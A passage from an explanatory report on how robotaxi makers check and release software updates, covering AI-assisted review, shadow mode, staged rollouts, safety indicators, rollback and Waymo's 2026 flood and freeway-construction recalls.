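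Real incidents are a better source of faults than a language model, which may leave out the kinds it also fails to notice. The company could, for example, recreate the interaction between Waymo's predictions and its priority-vehicle features in a different part of the software, though a well-known recall may already be in the models' training data.

#### Having people check a sample

People can also review a random sample of what the AI has approved. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the approved items are wrong, they need to check about 300 items and find no errors. In the illustrative company, a release has only 300 affected items, so repeating this check for each release would save almost no work.

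Pooling the samples over a year would save much more time. If engineers checked 12 items in each of the 26 releases, they would check 312 a year. At two hours each, this would take 624 hours, compared with 15,600 for checking everything. But the company could pool the results only if it used the same AI reviewer all year and the work stayed similar. A new version of the reviewer would need a new sample, much as an aviation company has to consider qualifying a tool again after modifying it.

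Engineers should judge each item before they see the AI's verdict, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to repeat the AI's mistakes. The sample may still miss the one dangerous error in a release, and a 1% error rate is far too high for the most serious hazards, so engineers would still have to check each item related to those hazards.

#### Checking with conventional software

Simulators and proof checkers do not learn from the text that language models train on, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes as those models. Nouri describes a system in which a language model writes driving code, a simulator tests it, and the model revises the code using the test report. The revisions increased the number of tests passed by 9.2%. The simulator can reject bad code however the model explains it, but only if someone has included a scenario in which the code fails.

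In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026), railway engineers used a language model to help turn the specifications of the European Train Control System into a catalogue of 147 rules for checking track data. Some of the model's work was plausible but wrong. In one case, Claude wrote a test scenario that passed the format checks but would not load in the simulation tool. The engineers caught other mistakes with their tools or by reading the model's work. They concluded that language models are useful for drafting but cannot replace checks by tools or human review.

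People have to read the specifications because a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. In the project on software libraries, the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, so the model did not have to decide by itself what counted as a failure. For a robotaxi, a person would have to write down when the car must stay stopped for a school bus. Then someone would have to check that the mathematical version also covers a bus with flashing lights and a broken stop arm.

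## Releasing in stages and watching the fleet

Some faults will get past tests, proofs and reviewers, so makers also need ways to find them on the road before they do much harm. A maker can run new software without letting it drive, release it to a few cars first, and watch for signs that the safety case relies on a wrong assumption. If the maker finds a problem, it can go back to the previous release or keep its cars away from the conditions that cause it.

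### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, new software runs on a car's computer and receives the same sensor data as the release that is driving. The car logs the new software's commands instead of sending them to the steering and brakes, so its mistakes endanger nobody.

The method works best for predictions that can be checked within a few seconds. In 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described how the company tested a network that predicted whether a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Customers' cars ran the network in the background, compared its predictions with what the other car did, and sent back cases that the network had got wrong, so nobody had to label those cases by hand.

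Planning is harder to check in shadow mode. If the new software would have braked but the old software did not, the car is soon somewhere the new software would not have taken it. Other road users are also reacting to the old software's driving. Engineers can therefore compare the two releases only over short stretches, and need simulation to estimate what would have happened next. For Waymo's school-bus fault, shadow mode could have logged the new release's command to start moving while the old release kept the car still.

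When two releases behave differently, someone has to decide which was right. If they disagree in an important way once every 1,000 miles, two million miles produce 2,000 disagreements. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 1,000 hours, twice as long as the illustrative company spends on triage for one release. Many of the disagreements will be improvements that the engineers intended.

### Limited rollout

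A small rollout lets the new software drive, but only in some of the cars. Under the same assumptions as the zero-failure rule, the chance of seeing a fault at least once is:

chance = 1 − e^(−rate × miles)

Suppose a fault appears once in 500,000 miles, and the fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025.

| Share of fleet with the new release | Miles in a week | Chance that the fault appears within a week | Time for a 95% chance |
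|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 18% | 15 weeks |
| 25% | 500,000 | 63% | 3 weeks |
| 100% | 2,000,000 | 98% | 5 days |

The fault takes 500,000 miles to appear on average, however many cars share the driving. A small rollout therefore delays the first event without making it less likely per mile. Its benefit is that the fault recurs less often while people work out what happened, and this benefit grows the longer they take. In the 38 days that Waymo took to decide on its school-bus fix, the fault in this example would appear about 22 more times on the whole fleet, but only about once on 5% of it.

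But a maker that releases every three weeks cannot keep each release on 5% of its cars for 15 weeks unless it runs and monitors several releases at once. As a compromise, it could put each release on 5% of its cars for a week, then on 25% for another week, before releasing to everyone. The fault would then have a 70% chance of appearing before the full release.

These figures hold only if someone recognises the fault when it appears. If the company notices only half of such events, the chance of finding the fault in the first week falls from 18% to about 10% on the small rollout, and from 98% to 86% on the whole fleet. The cars in the trial also have to drive in the conditions that trigger the fault. A month of driving in dry weather in Phoenix would reveal almost nothing about how the cars handle floods, so staff have to choose the cities, roads and seasons as well as the number of cars.

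### Safety indicators

An indicator that a company attaches to a claim in its safety case should give a warning before anyone gets hurt, so a count of injuries won't work. If the claim is that a car will stop before water it cannot cross, for example, the company could count how often its cars detect possible floodwater and keep driving. Most of those events would be harmless because the water was shallow, but each would be evidence against the claim.

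People have to choose these measures carefully, because a broad average can hide a serious weakness. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes Waymo's figure of more than 10,000 construction zones navigated per day. In a recall report to NHTSA, Waymo listed 13 cases between 11 April and 18 May 2026 in which its cars wrongly entered freeway construction zones. That is about one failure in 29,000 zones, but the daily total includes zones on city streets, and Waymo has not published how many were on freeways. A measure for freeway zones alone would have given a much clearer warning.

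Cars cannot send back everything they record, so they need triggers that select which events to save. Nouri and colleagues list triggers and data loggers among the basic requirements for monitoring a fleet. People have to write each trigger, so data from an event nobody anticipated may be lost before anyone looks for it.

Loba and colleagues find that many people in the car industry still treat the safety argument as something to finish just before release. They want companies to develop it alongside the system and keep monitoring it after release. They warn that engineers who collect evidence before they structure the argument tend to build it around whatever evidence they have. The choice of indicators can be biased in the same way, because hard braking is easier to count than a misunderstood closure sign.

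More indicators also mean more false alarms. If a company checks 200 indicators each week, and each has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by luck, analysts will have about 100 false alarms to investigate each year. Raising the thresholds would save them time but delay real warnings.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning the cars to the previous release. If a problem disappears afterwards, the update probably caused it. But if the fault used to appear once a week, engineers need about three weeks without it to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

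Before engineers bring back an old release, they need to check that it works with the current maps, vehicle hardware and remote workers' screens. They also have to list the improvements it would undo. Airlines that removed the faulty A320 software, for example, lost the protections it had added.

Rolling back to an earlier release cannot fix a fault that every earlier release shares. Waymo's flood recall covers its driving systems from March 2022 until the day a car drove into deep water, and its construction-zone recall also covers systems starting from March 2022. In both cases, Waymo had no earlier release it considered safe, so it restricted where its cars could go.

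### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio approached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Pope and Salazar (2026) report in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* that the flood swept the car away and that it was pulled out of Salado Creek days later.

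Waymo narrowed the operating domain of all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It changed their maps and used weather controls to keep them off faster roads when and where floods were more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The restriction was quick because it didn't change the driving software, but a car that reached deep water anyway might still have driven into it.

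Such a restriction depends on people and forecasts identifying the danger in time. In May, a downpour stranded another Waymo car in Atlanta, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo paused service there and reviewed places that might flood. By September, it had made its weather alerts react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and steer around it.

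Waymo drove its cars in San Antonio without customers for several weeks before it began taking passengers again in September. It opened the service to everyone on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). Driving empty cars protects passengers, though not other people on the road, and it tests flood detection only if it rains hard enough during those weeks.

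In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo now uses new flood software, but it has not identified the software as that remedy in its public statements about the return to service in San Antonio, so it is unclear whether the recall is complete.

### The freeway recall

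The construction-zone recall covers 3,871 vehicles and was less successful. In the table, the dates up to June come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) is the source for the return of public rides. Most of the later dates come from Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*.

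| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
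| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | All affected vehicles receive new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 30 July | Waymo announces the return of public freeway rides, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the operating domain to reduce the risk |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
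| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events and relaxed the restriction once it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. Those changes suited the problem in Phoenix, where the cars had missed signs for planned closures, but in the Bay Area the cars drove through gaps between cones. Waymo said those cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

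The June software addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made remote workers better able to help a car that had entered one. But this help is less useful at 100 km/h than on a city street, because the car covers about 280 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to answer.

The final remedy for the June recall reached every affected car, but similar incidents returned within months. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. The new incidents may have had different causes. Outsiders don't know how many closed lanes the cars passed, so they cannot tell whether the June software made such incidents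 rarer. At the start of December, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the new recall and keeping its cars off freeways.

California will lift its ban once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The ban makes that evidence harder to collect. Waymo's cars had eleven incidents in 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had reduced that rate at all, the fleet would have to drive its usual freeway miles for about 11 days without an incident. Test cars that drove a twentieth as many miles a day would need about seven months. Waymo can shorten the test by deliberately sending cars to closed lanes, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company may test with safety drivers outside California.

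### The dispute over speed

Staged rollouts and restrictions take time, and people disagree about how long a delay safety justifies. In a 2017 RAND study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In almost all of the hundreds of possible futures they modelled, introducing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The cars in the model kept improving after their introduction, and meanwhile they replaced human drivers who would have crashed more often.

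Waymo makes a similar argument from its own record. At the crash rates it reports, a fleet driving four million miles a week has about 12 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have over the same distance. Shutting the fleet down for a week could therefore cause about 12 more injury crashes if people drove those miles themselves.

Delaying an update does much less harm than delaying the introduction of a safer car, because the existing release keeps driving. Suppose a new release would reduce Waymo's injury crashes by 10%. Waymo's cars have about 2.7 such crashes a week, so a week's delay would lead to about 0.27 extra crashes. A faulty release that doubled the rate would cause about eight extra crashes in three weeks. A week of extra checking per update would then be worthwhile if it stopped at least one such faulty release in every 30 updates. The RAND study's strong argument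 for putting a safer car on the road is therefore only a weak argument for rushing updates to cars already in service.

Delaying an update carries its own risk when the existing release has a known, dangerous fault. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car had a collision at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, 26 weeks after the collision. If a safe fix was ready much earlier, each week of waiting exposed more people to the fault.

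Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, and others argue that fast fixes put unverified changes on public roads. A rushed correction can introduce a new fault or remove only one of several causes. Waymo began installing its June freeway software 29 days after the Bay Area incidents, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Whatever checks Waymo made did not ensure that its cars would stay out of closed lanes, though this doesn't prove that it skipped any.

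According to Clubic, Koopman attributes some of Waymo's trouble with details such as a gap between two cones to its move towards end-to-end AI. A network trained on examples can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. Waymo's design is only partly end-to-end, but if Koopman is right, engineers could correct the car's response to one arrangement of cones and still have little idea how it will respond to the next.

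Koopman and Widen also argue, as Nouri and colleagues summarise it, that a lower average crash rate can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. A robotaxi fleet might injure fewer people overall while creating a new danger for road workers. That would be a gain in RAND's comparison, which counts total deaths. A road worker could reasonably disagree, especially if the company could have removed the danger by keeping its cars off freeways for another month.

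Releasing too soon can also cause delays. California revoked Cruise's permits soon after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian, and Nouri and colleagues cite the case as an example of how releasing without enough confidence can set back or end a whole project. Waymo lost its California freeway service in a similar way. A full estimate of the downsides of waiting would have to account for the months of service a company loses by releasing too soon.

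Restricting operations eases the dispute. While the cars stay off freeways, they do not endanger road workers there, even if the fix takes longer. But riders have longer trips and may pay more, and people may be hurt because a rider chose to drive instead. For a school-bus or flood hazard, a company can often keep its cars off a few roads or suspend service for a few hours and maintain most of its service. It has fewer options when the fault could appear anywhere, as when a car misunderstands a police officer's signal.

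Better evidence could partly settle how quickly companies should release updates. Companies would strengthen the case for speed by showing that nearly all their releases reduced harm, that new faults were rare, and that people had been hurt while finished fixes waited for approval. Slower releases would be easier to justify if another week or two of checks would have caught many of the faults that reached the road, or if hurried fixes often failed.

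A company that owns its fleet could give each new release to a random half of its cars in the same cities and compare the two halves. This would separate the effect of the software from that of weather and traffic. Injury crashes are too rare for this comparison. At Waymo's present mileage and crash rate, a 10% drop in the injury crash rate would take about 20 years to detect, and even a doubling would take about four months. The company would have to compare more frequent events, such as entries into closed lanes. It would also have to record when each fault first appeared, which check missed it, and how long a better check would have taken.
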